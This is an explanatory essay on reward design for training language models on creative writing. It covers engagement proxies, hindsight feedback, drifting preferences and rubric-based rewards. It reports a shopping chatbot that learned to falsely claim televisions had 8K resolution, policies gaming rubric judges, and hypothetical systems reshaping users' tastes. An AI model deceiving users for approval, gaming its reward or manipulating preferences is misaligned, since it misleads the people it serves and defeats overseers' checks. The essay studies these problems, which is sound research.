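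The result changes when readers can leave. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models writers who compete for a platform's recommendations. Tricks attract engagement with less effort than quality does, but they annoy readers, who leave if a work isn't worth their time. A writer who uses more tricks therefore needs more quality to keep readers, so the two rise together in the model. Twitter data showed the same correlation. Making tricks harder to use can even lower the average quality of what people read, because writers who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

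So the third step fails here too, although readers don't necessarily benefit and in some cases would be better off with random recommendations. The model also assumes that readers can tell in advance whether a work is worth their time, which they can't do with a misleading advertisement. Paid raters can't leave, so nothing forces a policy trained on their ratings to compensate for its tricks.

### Crisps and salad

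In all these models a reaction is a number attached to a work. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, instead study conflict within a person. A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

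Their model gives each person two selves. The impulsive one, "system 1", takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. The considered one, "system 2", looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all, but it can only end a visit when system 1 isn't interested in continuing. If v is the average value of an item to system 2 and W is the value of the time it takes, then

expected benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

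expected items consumed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. The paper calls p "moreishness", the chance that the item appeals to system 1. The second term in each formula comes from the part of the visit after system 2 has had enough.

Suppose a website publishes a serial story in short chapters, with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.8. If p is 0, a visitor reads five chapters on average and gains 2.5 units of benefit. The website then trains a policy to end every chapter on a cliffhanger, which raises p to 0.7. The visitor now reads 7.3 chapters on average but gains less than 0.2 units. Improving the chapters to raise q instead could also have increased the average to 7.3, but with a benefit of about 3.7, so the website can't tell the two cases apart by reading time.

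As the website raises p, reading time grows until the benefit reaches zero, at about p = 0.71. Beyond that, system 2 stops visiting and reading time drops to zero, so the website would suddenly lose its most engaged readers.

In the paper's model, appeals to impulse aren't always harmful. If cliffhangers also make the chapters more enjoyable on reflection, reading time and benefit rise together at first and then diverge. Engagement can therefore be a good proxy for benefit at one stage of training and a bad one later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses the same two selves and notes that its framework covers language models optimised for human approval as well as video feeds.

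### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a conflict exists on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then read the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

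Overall, users slightly preferred the posts that the ranking chose, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they liked its choices less, by 0.18. The ranking also favoured posts that expressed anger (by 0.47) and hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site.

Engagement and stated preference diverged for one kind of post but roughly agreed overall, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that optimising for reactions always works against what people want. However, Twitter's ranking could only choose among posts people had already written, whereas a policy can write new ones to suit the reward.

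Stated preferences also had problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's posts by these preferences, anger and partisanship decreased, but mostly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The re-ranking used only about 20 posts per user, so a larger selection might give a different result. Users also answered just after reading each post, so their stated preferences, though more deliberate than clicks, were still some way from considered judgements.

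### Asking again after the consequences

Another way to get beyond the first reaction is to collect ratings after people know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with chatbots that advised shoppers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A language model played the shopper, decided what to buy and rated the chatbot.

When a chatbot was trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, a language model simulated the outcome of the purchase, and the customer rated the chatbot after learning that outcome. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve its rating by making the customer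 expect too much.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who each had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution. The participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated it again, and chose whether to keep or return the product. The scale for real value assigns −1 to an unsuitable purchase, 0 to no purchase, and 1 to the cheapest suitable product.

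| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Rating in hindsight (1–5) | Real value | Regretted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. First ratings correlated clearly with how well people had done when they used the second chatbot, but not significantly when they used the one trained on immediate feedback. Training on people's immediate reactions had apparently made those reactions much less informative about how well people had done.

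The method depends on a hidden fact that later comes out, such as a television's resolution, but a reader learns nothing comparable in the week after reading a story. The safeguard against flattery also fails, because a simulator must be given the story to predict what someone will think of it next week, whereas it can predict whether a television will suit someone without being given the chatbot's sales talk. The policy could then write for the simulator, whose prediction would be one more predicted reaction.

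For creative work, a developer would therefore have to follow up with real readers. Some recent papers propose this for chatbots in general. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret instead of approval right after a reply. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) warns that one-off judgements can mislead when the consequences come later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) extends the concern to society, which may suffer harms that no individual user would report.

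### When the reaction is the point

All these arguments assume that a work has some quality or benefit that people's reactions can fail to reflect. Someone who writes jokes, songs or slogans might answer that the reaction is what the work is for. A joke that makes a room laugh has succeeded, and a critic who says the laugh came too easily may only mean that people with the critic's taste wouldn't have laughed. On this view, people who appeal to "real quality" are replacing one group's reactions with another's. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat system 2's preferences as a person's "actual" ones, but someone who enjoys crisps could say that wanting crisps is as much an actual preference as wanting salad. Someone could likewise suspect that Hume's judges only express their own group's taste.

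This objection is strong, but the argument about training doesn't require a measure of quality separate from people's reactions. Comparing the same people's reactions at different times and levels of attention is enough. The owner of the bicycle shop could ask customers about a line when they first see it and again after a month of walking past it. She could also ask some who had only glanced at it and some who had thought about it. If all the answers agreed, her critics would have little basis for objecting, and a reward based on the first glance would work as well as any other. If the answers differed, someone who thinks quality is only a matter of reactions would still have to choose which reactions the reward should predict.

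Which reaction to predict depends partly on what the work is for. Most people hear a joke only once or twice, so most of its value is in the first laugh. People play a song they like many times, and the tenth hearing matters at least as much as the first. A repair shop's slogan is meant to bring in customers, who may not need a repair until months after they first see it. A click or a quick vote therefore records the relevant reaction fairly well for the joke, less well for the song, and worst for the slogan.

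People still disagree about how much authority the later reaction should have, and it isn't always the better one. Someone may disown a laugh because colleagues disapproved of the joke, or tire of a good line just from seeing it every day. Readers who have heard that a poem is great may work harder on it, and their extra attention can create the merit they seem to find. A person can also decide, after careful thought, that they want an easy pleasure such as crisps. Different people's considered reactions may conflict too, as they did over plain and ornate prose, and asking everyone again next month would not settle whose reactions a developer should use.

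## What happens when people's judgement changes?

Asking people again next month brings another difficulty, because their answers may change even if nobody was wrong the first time. Suppose the bicycle shop's customers liked "Never look for parking again" in spring and dislike it by autumn. There are four possible explanations:

- Comparing the line with others taught them what they wanted from a slogan. Researchers call this *criteria drift*.
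- They have seen the line too often. Advertisers call this *wear-out*.
- Fashion moved for outside reasons. The town may have built a car park, for example, so jokes about parking no longer make sense.
- The model that writes the town's slogans changed their taste, perhaps by giving them so many jokes that they now want plain information.

The right remedy depends on why people's judgement changed. If customers have only just worked out what they want, the developer should ask them to redo their early ratings. If they are tired of the line, the model should write something else. If fashion has moved, the developer needs new votes. But if the model itself changed people's taste, new votes will partly reflect the model's influence.

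### A test that separates the causes

Vote totals can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment could. A developer could randomly assign readers to two groups. For a month, one group would read the model's stories and the other would read the same number of stories by people. Everyone would rate the same unlabelled passages before and after that month. Some passages would contain phrases the model uses very often, and others would share its style without those phrases.

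To detect criteria drift, the developer also has readers rate a few passages twice in the first session, with other grading in between. People also change their scores for no reason, as the wine judges did, so some readers take a break between the two ratings instead, for comparison.

| Cause | What the developer would see |
|---|---|
| Criteria drift | Ratings change within the first session, mainly among readers who did the extra grading |
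| Wear-out | Only readers of the model's stories change, and only on passages with the familiar phrases |
| Outside fashion | Both groups change by about the same amount |
| Influence of the model | Only readers of the model's stories change, on the fresh passages too |

Several causes can act at once, and wear-out is hard to distinguish from influence because people can tire of a whole style as well as a phrase. The test can also miss some of the model's influence. If the model's prose is already widespread, readers in the other group will see it outside the experiment, and both groups' judgements will change together, as they would if fashion had changed.

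### Standards that form during grading

The best-known study of criteria drift is *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024). They watched nine people who build products with language models use a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria for a model's outputs, has the user mark some outputs good or bad, and searches for automatic checks that agree with those marks. The outputs were lists of the well-known people and things mentioned in 100 tweets.

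Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They added new ones when they met a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones. Two participants had a rule that every item on a list should be a proper noun. At first they marked any list that broke it as bad, but after seeing how often the model did so, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant said a rule about hashtags was "hard to know until you see it". One twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

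The study is small and its task was not creative. Judges of stories probably know even less about their criteria in advance, but the study did not test this. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs. It asks how much of this is a real change in standards and how much is a response to the particular outputs people saw.

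Raters may judge better by the end of a session because they have learned what to look for. They may also relax a rule because the model keeps breaking it, so that their standard moves towards the model's output. In either case, they judge early and late preference pairs by different criteria, and a reward model fitted to all the pairs learns a mixture. Having raters redo their first few pairs would reveal the change, but the developer would still have to decide which set of answers to keep.

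### Measuring wear-out

An advertisement can wear out even when what a person wants from it stays the same. Someone who has always liked surprises may enjoy a joke less by its fifth showing because it no longer surprises them.

An average click-through rate can hide a change in people's judgement of an advertisement. Suppose 4% of people click on it the first time they see it, 3% the second time and 2% the third. A campaign that always reaches new people averages 4%, and one that reaches the same people three times averages 3%. A reward model fitted to the first campaign's clicks would overrate the advertisement for an audience that sees it every day.

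Plotting the click rate against the number of earlier views isn't enough to measure the effect either. If people stop seeing the advertisement once they click, the remaining viewers are less interested, and the click rate falls even if nobody has tired of the advertisement. To avoid this, the advertiser has to randomize how often each person sees it.

People can also tire of a pattern they see in many different texts, even if they read each text only once. Baidu penalises repeated phrases partly for this reason.

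### Have readers learned to dislike AI prose?

Many people say they can recognise AI writing and are sick of it. This would be a learned dislike of the style only if readers can spot it and like it less than they used to.

Readers can learn to spot AI-generated text. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told after each pair whether they were right learned to tell the texts apart. Those who weren't told made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) studied the explanations that people skilled at detecting AI text gave when they were right. Vocabulary came up in 57.1% of their explanations for articles by OpenAI's o1-Pro, and in 42.3% when the model had instructions to avoid typical AI words.

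*Why Is AI Bad at Writing?* (Wang, 2026) argues that the obvious signs of AI writing are unreliable because they change once someone acts on them. Recent Claude models use "load-bearing" so often that it has become a joke, and Wang expects Anthropic to train it away. This is one writer's opinion, but it describes a plausible cycle in which readers tire of one habit, developers remove it, and another takes its place.

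Some readers complain that books seem to be written by AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, mostly non-fiction. In about 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer suspected that an AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI (only 13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in every other category. Some reviewers cited evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. Dibia collected the reviews in a single week of 2026, so they can't show whether complaints are becoming more common.

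The loose use of the word also suggests that people may dislike a text first and then suspect that AI wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to credit pictures they liked to human artists, whatever the actual source. If people judge prose the same way, they may sometimes say "it sounds like AI" when they only mean that they don't like it.

Experiments that change only the label avoid this problem, because every reader judges the same text. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 such experiments, with 27,491 participants, for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, apparently because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business.

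A smaller experiment found no reliable penalty. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had 254 Americans each read one of two very short stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rating out of 7 was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 when there was no label. The gap of 0.20 between the two labels has a margin of error of roughly 0.44. A 6.2% penalty would be about 0.3 points, so the result is compatible with a penalty of that size or with none. The label had a much larger effect on readers' estimates of how long the story took to write, typically about two and a half hours for the human author and six minutes for Claude.

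The same experiment suggests one way the penalty could change over time. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as Claude's, while those who liked AI made little or no distinction. If the public's opinion of AI improves or worsens, the average penalty will probably shrink or grow accordingly, even if the prose stays the same, which would be a change of fashion in the sense used here.

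It is less clear whether the penalty has changed over time. An earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported no meaningful effect of disclosure for some kinds of text. Dislike may have grown since then, but the results could also differ because the experiments used different texts or were different sizes.

Disliking the label is different from disliking the style, and a reward model has access only to the style. Together, these studies show that some readers can learn to recognise AI prose and that many mark it down when told AI wrote it, but not that readers now dislike prose they would have enjoyed in 2023. Testing that would require showing the same unlabelled texts to similar readers in different years.

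### A frozen reward

A small example shows why any such change would matter for training. Suppose one model writes all the stories on a website, and a certain phrase changes how much readers like a story by

0.5 − f

where f is the share of stories that contain the phrase. Readers enjoy it when it is rare and dislike it when it is common.

At the start, 1% of stories contain the phrase, so it is worth 0.49. By the Bradley–Terry formula, readers prefer a story with the phrase to an equally good one without it 62% of the time. The developer fits a reward model to their votes, and the model learns to add 0.49 for the phrase. The developer then freezes the reward model and trains the policy against it.

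With a penalty weight β of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of using the phrase by exp(0.49/0.05), or about 18,000. This raises the odds from 1:99 to about 182:1, so 99.5% of the stories now contain the phrase. Readers prefer a story without it 62% of the time, but the reward model still adds 0.49 to the score of nearly every story.

| Share of stories with the phrase | Worth to the reader of a story that has it | Frozen score | Average gain over all stories |
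|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.50 | 0.49 | −0.50 |

The score went wrong because it was based on the story alone, while the phrase's value also depends on all the other stories.

The last column also shows that keeping the score up to date wouldn't fully solve the problem. The total benefit to readers is highest when a quarter of the stories contain the phrase. Adding it to one more story is then still worth 0.25 to that story's reader, but it makes the phrase slightly staler in every other story that contains it. A reward that scores one story at a time includes that gain but not the loss to other readers. Even with current scores, it would keep favouring the phrase until half the stories had it and it was worth nothing.

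### Refitting, and giving old votes less weight

The simplest response to changing taste is to refit the reward model on only recent votes, which researchers call a sliding window. However, there may be few recent votes. Suppose the developer has 2,000 old votes on the phrase, 62% of them in its favour, and 100 new ones. A share estimated from 100 votes is typically off by about 5 percentage points by chance. If the true share has fallen to 38%, the new votes give a far better estimate than the old ones. If it has fallen only to 60%, discarding the old votes replaces an error of about 2 points with a likely error of 5.

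Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, developed a softer method called non-stationary direct preference optimisation. It works like ordinary direct preference optimisation, but multiplies each pair's contribution to the loss by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is when the judge voted, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, the newest votes have full weight, and votes from 14 steps earlier have about half. If votes arrive at a steady rate, the whole history counts for as much as 20 steps of new votes.

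The researchers tested the method on artificially changed preferences. In one test, the answers to survey questions moved gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The method predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, against about 55% for methods that ignored dates. When preferences changed suddenly and recently, the gap reached 20%. When they did not change, the method did as well as the ordinary method. In a simpler simulation, a sliding window reached about the same accuracy but took longer to train. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the model could infer the trend, hardly helped.

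These results show that the method works when the drift is large and the votes carry dates, but not how much drift real preference data contain. The method's guarantee also improves more slowly as data are added. In the theoretical analysis, the guaranteed error falls with the fourth root of the number of pairs, whereas with standard methods it falls with the square root when preferences are fixed. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four times as many. The best γ depends on how much preferences have moved, which the theory assumes the developer knows.

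The weights also depend only on each vote's age. A vote against a garbled story loses weight as quickly as a vote for a fashionable phrase, even though garbled stories stay unpopular. A developer with few new votes could end up with a reward model that matches this year's tastes but has become worse at detecting basic faults.

### When the model changes its own data

Refitting has a more serious problem when the policy's own output changed people's judgement. In the example above, the developer collects new votes once 99.5% of the stories contain the phrase, and the refitted reward model subtracts about 0.5 for it. Training again from the original model then leaves the phrase in only about one story in two million. The phrase is now fresh again, so the next round of votes would bring it back if it included enough stories with the phrase.

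*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. One of its examples behaves the same way. The outcome is 0 when the model predicts 0.5 or more and 1 otherwise, so each retrained model is wrong and the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

"Performative Prediction" calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Retraining such a model on that data changes nothing. The paper proves that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data changes only slightly when the model changes.

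The penalty for moving away from the starting model can also reduce the swings in the phrase example. If β is 0.2 instead of 0.05, each new reward changes the policy less. The share of stories with the phrase goes from 1% to 10%, then 7%, then 8%, and settles just under 8%, which is below the 25% that would please readers most.

Stability also doesn't guarantee the best predictions. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a coin toss, and the more confidently it predicts heads, the more likely heads becomes. With suitable numbers, a model that predicts a 75% chance of heads makes the true chance exactly 75%, so it is stable. A model that predicts 83% raises the true chance to only 77%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Similarly, a reward model could become more accurate by making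 readers' tastes more uniform, and anyone judging it by its accuracy score would count that as progress.

Feedback can also be self-fulfilling. A website that puts stories with high predicted votes at the top of the page will get more votes for them, as the download counts did for songs in the Music Lab. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this case with a simple model. If q is the part of a story's votes that doesn't depend on its score, b is the strength of the feedback and δ is a penalty on large scores, then

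next score = (q + b · current score) / (1 + δ)

Suppose q is 1, b is 0.6 and there is no penalty. The score starts at 0, rises to 1, then 1.6, and eventually settles at 2.5. Dividing the second change, 0.6, by the first, 1, gives b, and subtracting the feedback from the latest score gives q. Two rounds of retraining are enough to separate the story's own appeal from the effect of promoting it. A negative b would mean that promotion put readers off. Hardt also proves that a large enough penalty makes the scores settle even when the feedback is very strong.

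The calculation fails if fashion changes at the same time. If q rises to 1.3 between the two rounds, the score goes to 1.9 instead of 1.6, and the developer wrongly concludes that b is 0.9. The test described earlier therefore compares randomly chosen groups of readers instead of relying on past scores. Hardt suggests that the stable part might be a work's intrinsic quality, but it could also include a lasting prejudice, such as a preference for long stories.

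### Whose judgement should count?

If a model can change what people like, it can raise its reward by making them easier to please. Even if we could measure that influence perfectly, we would still have to decide which of a person's changing preferences the model should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers to this question, using small invented cases.

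In one case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the idea, and by his original standards the first one is worth −100 points. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who values each further one at 100 points. In a second case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet. A system could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. In a third, clickbait pleases a user at first and then destroys their trust in the recommendations.

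| Whose judgement counts | Why it seems right | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one having the experience | Converting Bob pays off by the third step |
| The person at the end | People often judge best in hindsight | Converting Bob pays off at once, since only the convert's opinion counts |
| The person at the start | The system seems to gain nothing by changing their mind | It pushes Derek into a life he hates, and if Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one |
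| The person they would have become without the system | People can still grow naturally | Derek would still have longed to be a poet, so it still pushes him |
| The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their preferences on their natural course | It rules out influence | Often the system can only do nothing, and it can't improve anyone's judgement |
| The person now, with no thought for later steps | The system can't plan to change anyone | It chooses clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later |
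| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Some judgements deserve more authority | Someone has to choose, and serving the Derek who longs to be a poet still turns him into one who hates it |
| Every version, each of whom must find the system at least as good as doing nothing | No version of the person is worse off | Bob's two selves disagree, so the system does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary preference training to serving the person as they are after the interaction, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. They also point out that regularly retraining the reward model may not help. Once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will sincerely vote for more of them, and the retrained model will correctly reflect his wishes.

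The cases show that each answer can fail, but not how often. Training on single replies also gives a model little opportunity to plan a gradual change in someone's taste. But a model with millions of readers could change what they find normal without planning to, by writing so much of what they read.

Carroll and colleagues observe that the same points can also result from influence that most people would welcome. Suppose a reading app gives someone difficult poems that she dislikes for a week and then loves. Her points could match Bob's, so any rule that uses only the points must treat the two cases alike. Before training a model that might influence readers like her, a developer would have to decide which changes of taste are legitimate. The developer can't decide this from her votes, because she votes against the poems in the first week and for them in the second.

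## Which training methods hold up better, and what do they cost?

A developer who has decided whose judgement to follow still needs a reward that stays useful while a policy trains against it. Ordinary preference training gives each output one overall score, and a policy can learn to raise that score by repeating a trick, such as mentioning a galaxy in every story. Newer methods split the score into written criteria, replace it with comparisons, derive it from experts' edits and comments, or fit it to a single reader. These methods need more computing or more of experts' time, and most of the evidence for them comes from other language models.

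### Turning criteria into a score

Rubrics have become a standard alternative. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues gave an LLM judge a list of criteria for each request and used its verdict as the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) set out a common formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each criterion describes either a virtue or a fault and has a weight:

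R = (weights of virtues present + weights of faults absent) / (sum of all weights)

Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop gives a line 3 points for saying what the shop does, 2 for being something no other bicycle shop could use, and 1 for not containing a pun. "Good bikes, honestly mended" scores 4/6, "Wheely good repairs" scores 3/6 and "Never look for parking again" scores 1/6. If she disagrees with that order, she can see which criterion to change, whereas a reward model would give her only a single number for each line.

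The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a related method to train its language model Kimi K2 on general tasks. According to the model's technical report (2025), Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers against several rubrics. Some rubrics targeted known tricks, such as opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot kept training the judge on tasks with checkable answers to keep its verdicts on other tasks reliable. The company acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question calls for doubt.

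A policy can also satisfy every criterion and still write badly. "We repair bikes at 14 Mill Lane" scores 6/6 on the shop owner's rubric but is forgettable. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. When they trained models for 200 steps on one criterion each, such as plot coherence, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

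### How policies exploit a rubric

A policy can gain from a rubric's omissions or from the judge's mistakes in applying it. Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by training a small model on medical and science questions, with either a cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many of them three leading models all marked as unmet.

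With the weaker judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Both judges mistakenly gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part criterion, for claims the answer never stated, and for material that was merely on the right topic. Criteria for fiction often have two parts as well, so a judge that checks whether an ending "is surprising and follows from the story" might credit an ending that is only surprising.

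Using a stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that leading models preferred the trained model's answers when judging by the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when asked for an overall preference without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. These rubrics were for medicine and science, and a rubric for short stories probably leaves out more.

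Motwani and colleagues' results with a fixed rubric for fiction are consistent with this. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against its starting version stalled at around 55–65%. Its stories repeated phrases more often, and some contained stray foreign words.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose removing a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single trick raises the score every time. The same criteria apply to all outputs for a given prompt, so the scores stay comparable. If a rubric states one requirement three times, removing half the criteria at random eliminates that requirement only one time in eight (0.5³), so a variant of the method removes similar criteria together. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, because the judge already checks the whole list at once.

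Again the tasks were medical and scientific. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policies on questions from outside the training set:

| 8-billion-parameter model, science questions | Best score during training | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria removed at each step | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The seven-point gain in the last column is the paper's best result, but stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a model that scored ten points higher than the late average with dropout.

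Stopping at the peak requires a way to detect it, and Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much to run as their training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. That difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In all four of their runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models' scores peaked.

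In fiction, the evidence on removing criteria from the rubric is mixed. When Motwani and colleagues tried it, the trained model's stories beat the starting model's in 65.7% of GPT-5.2's comparisons on one benchmark, up from 57.5% with the full rubric. On another benchmark, the win rate fell from 61.1% to 55.4%.

All these studies rely on a stronger judge to infer that the policy is gaming the reward, and that judge may be wrong too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by planting known biases in the training judge. The researchers then know which biases the policy might exploit, and can check whether an automatic detector finds them. A developer could do the same for fiction by planting a bias toward, for example, stories in which a grandmother dies.

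### Comparing outputs with each other

Ziegler and colleagues stopped asking human raters for marks out of ten because the marks drifted, and an LLM judge's marks have similar problems. Several methods therefore have the judge compare outputs instead. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a system trained mainly on Chinese texts, one output from each group of 16 serves as a temporary reference. A generative reward model compares the others with it, and training favours those that win. The developers tracked progress with a second reward model, which they trained on their own test data. Its verdicts closely matched human evaluations of that data.

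They needed a separate measure because the training reward can't show progress. If a judge compares every pair among eight stories, each comparison has one winner, so the average win rate is always 50%, however good the stories are. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which runs small tournaments among long-form answers to avoid comparing every pair, warns that, for a similar reason, its reward curve doesn't show when to stop training.

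*Tournament Style RL* compares each output with a fixed set of reference answers of varying quality, which the developer collects and ranks before training. The reward is the share of references the output beats, so a joke that beats seven of ten scores 0.7, and a rising average means the policy is winning more often. The method outperformed existing ones on four subjective tasks, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. But a policy that beats all the references can learn nothing more from them, and before that it may find a trick that works against those particular references.

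Rubric Curriculum RL combines comparisons with a rubric that grows during training. It builds on the idea in Karpathy's remark about paperclip poems, that picking a good piece of writing is easier than producing one. Motwani and colleagues checked that this also holds for models. They had Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, write several stories and pick the best one. GPT-5.2 preferred the picked stories to the model's ordinary ones, and did so more often when Qwen3-4B had more stories to pick from.

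The starting model therefore serves as the judge, and the policy needs no human ratings or stronger teacher. The policy writes eight stories for a prompt, and the judge compares every pair on a single criterion. Every 100 steps, the developer adds another criterion, which gets half the total weight, while the earlier ones share the other half equally. At step 350 there are four criteria, so the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. A story that beats six of its seven rivals on the newest criterion and three of seven on each of the others receives

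R = 1/2 · 6/7 + 3 · 1/6 · 3/7 ≈ 0.64

By the time the policy starts to exploit one criterion, another matters more. The drawback is the amount of computing required. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so once all 13 criteria are in use, each prompt requires 364 verdicts. With 16 stories, it would require 1,560. But the judge has only 4 billion parameters, so each verdict takes little computing.

The main result is that three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. Each annotator compared 500 pairs of stories, one from each model, in random order. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, so any two agreed about 80% of the time on average, a high rate for judgements of taste. The paper does not describe the annotators as writers or editors, so they may have been more like Ouyang and colleagues' contractors than Kaufman and colleagues'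 poets.

These annotators' judgements showed that the training improved a small model's stories. The annotators didn't compare the method with any other, so the evidence that it beats a fixed rubric comes only from language models. GPT-5.2 preferred stories from the method to those from a fixed rubric 71.4% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's judgements were less favourable. It preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 59.2% of the time, but gave them a slightly lower score on a benchmark's rubric (40.0 against 40.8 out of 100).

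The growing rubric may also matter less than the method's name suggests. The full method won 73.9% of GPT-5.2's comparisons with the starting model on the main fiction benchmark. The win rate was still 69.6% when training used comparisons but included all the criteria from the start. It fell to 55.7% when training kept the growing rubric but used absolute scores instead of comparisons. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced the win rate to 50.5%, so in this case the usual safeguard removed almost all of the gain.

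Comparison also leaves the judge's taste unchanged. If the judge favors stories with a dying grandmother, a story that has one will beat a story that doesn't. Once every story has one, including her no longer gives a story an advantage, but the judge has no reason to penalize it either. Motwani and colleagues report that their policy kept most of its randomness in word choice. This makes a total collapse into one story less likely, but the policy can still repeat the same plot in different words.

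### Editors' changes and experts' comments

An editor's changes show which sentences needed work, which a preference between two whole stories can't show. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used paragraphs that language models wrote and professional writers edited to remove clichés, overwrought phrases and needless explanation. Each pair consists of the same paragraph before and after editing, so topic and plot can't explain why one version is better.

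The reward model trained on these edits was right about 74% of the time on a collection of writing comparisons, where most general-purpose models did little better than chance. The researchers used it to choose among several revisions of a draft. Nine experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the scores differed by more than one point. That is better evidence than most methods have, but choosing among a few revisions gives little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. A policy trained against it might learn to score well by writing paragraphs with nothing in them to correct. A reward based on line edits also doesn't measure whether the story was worth telling.

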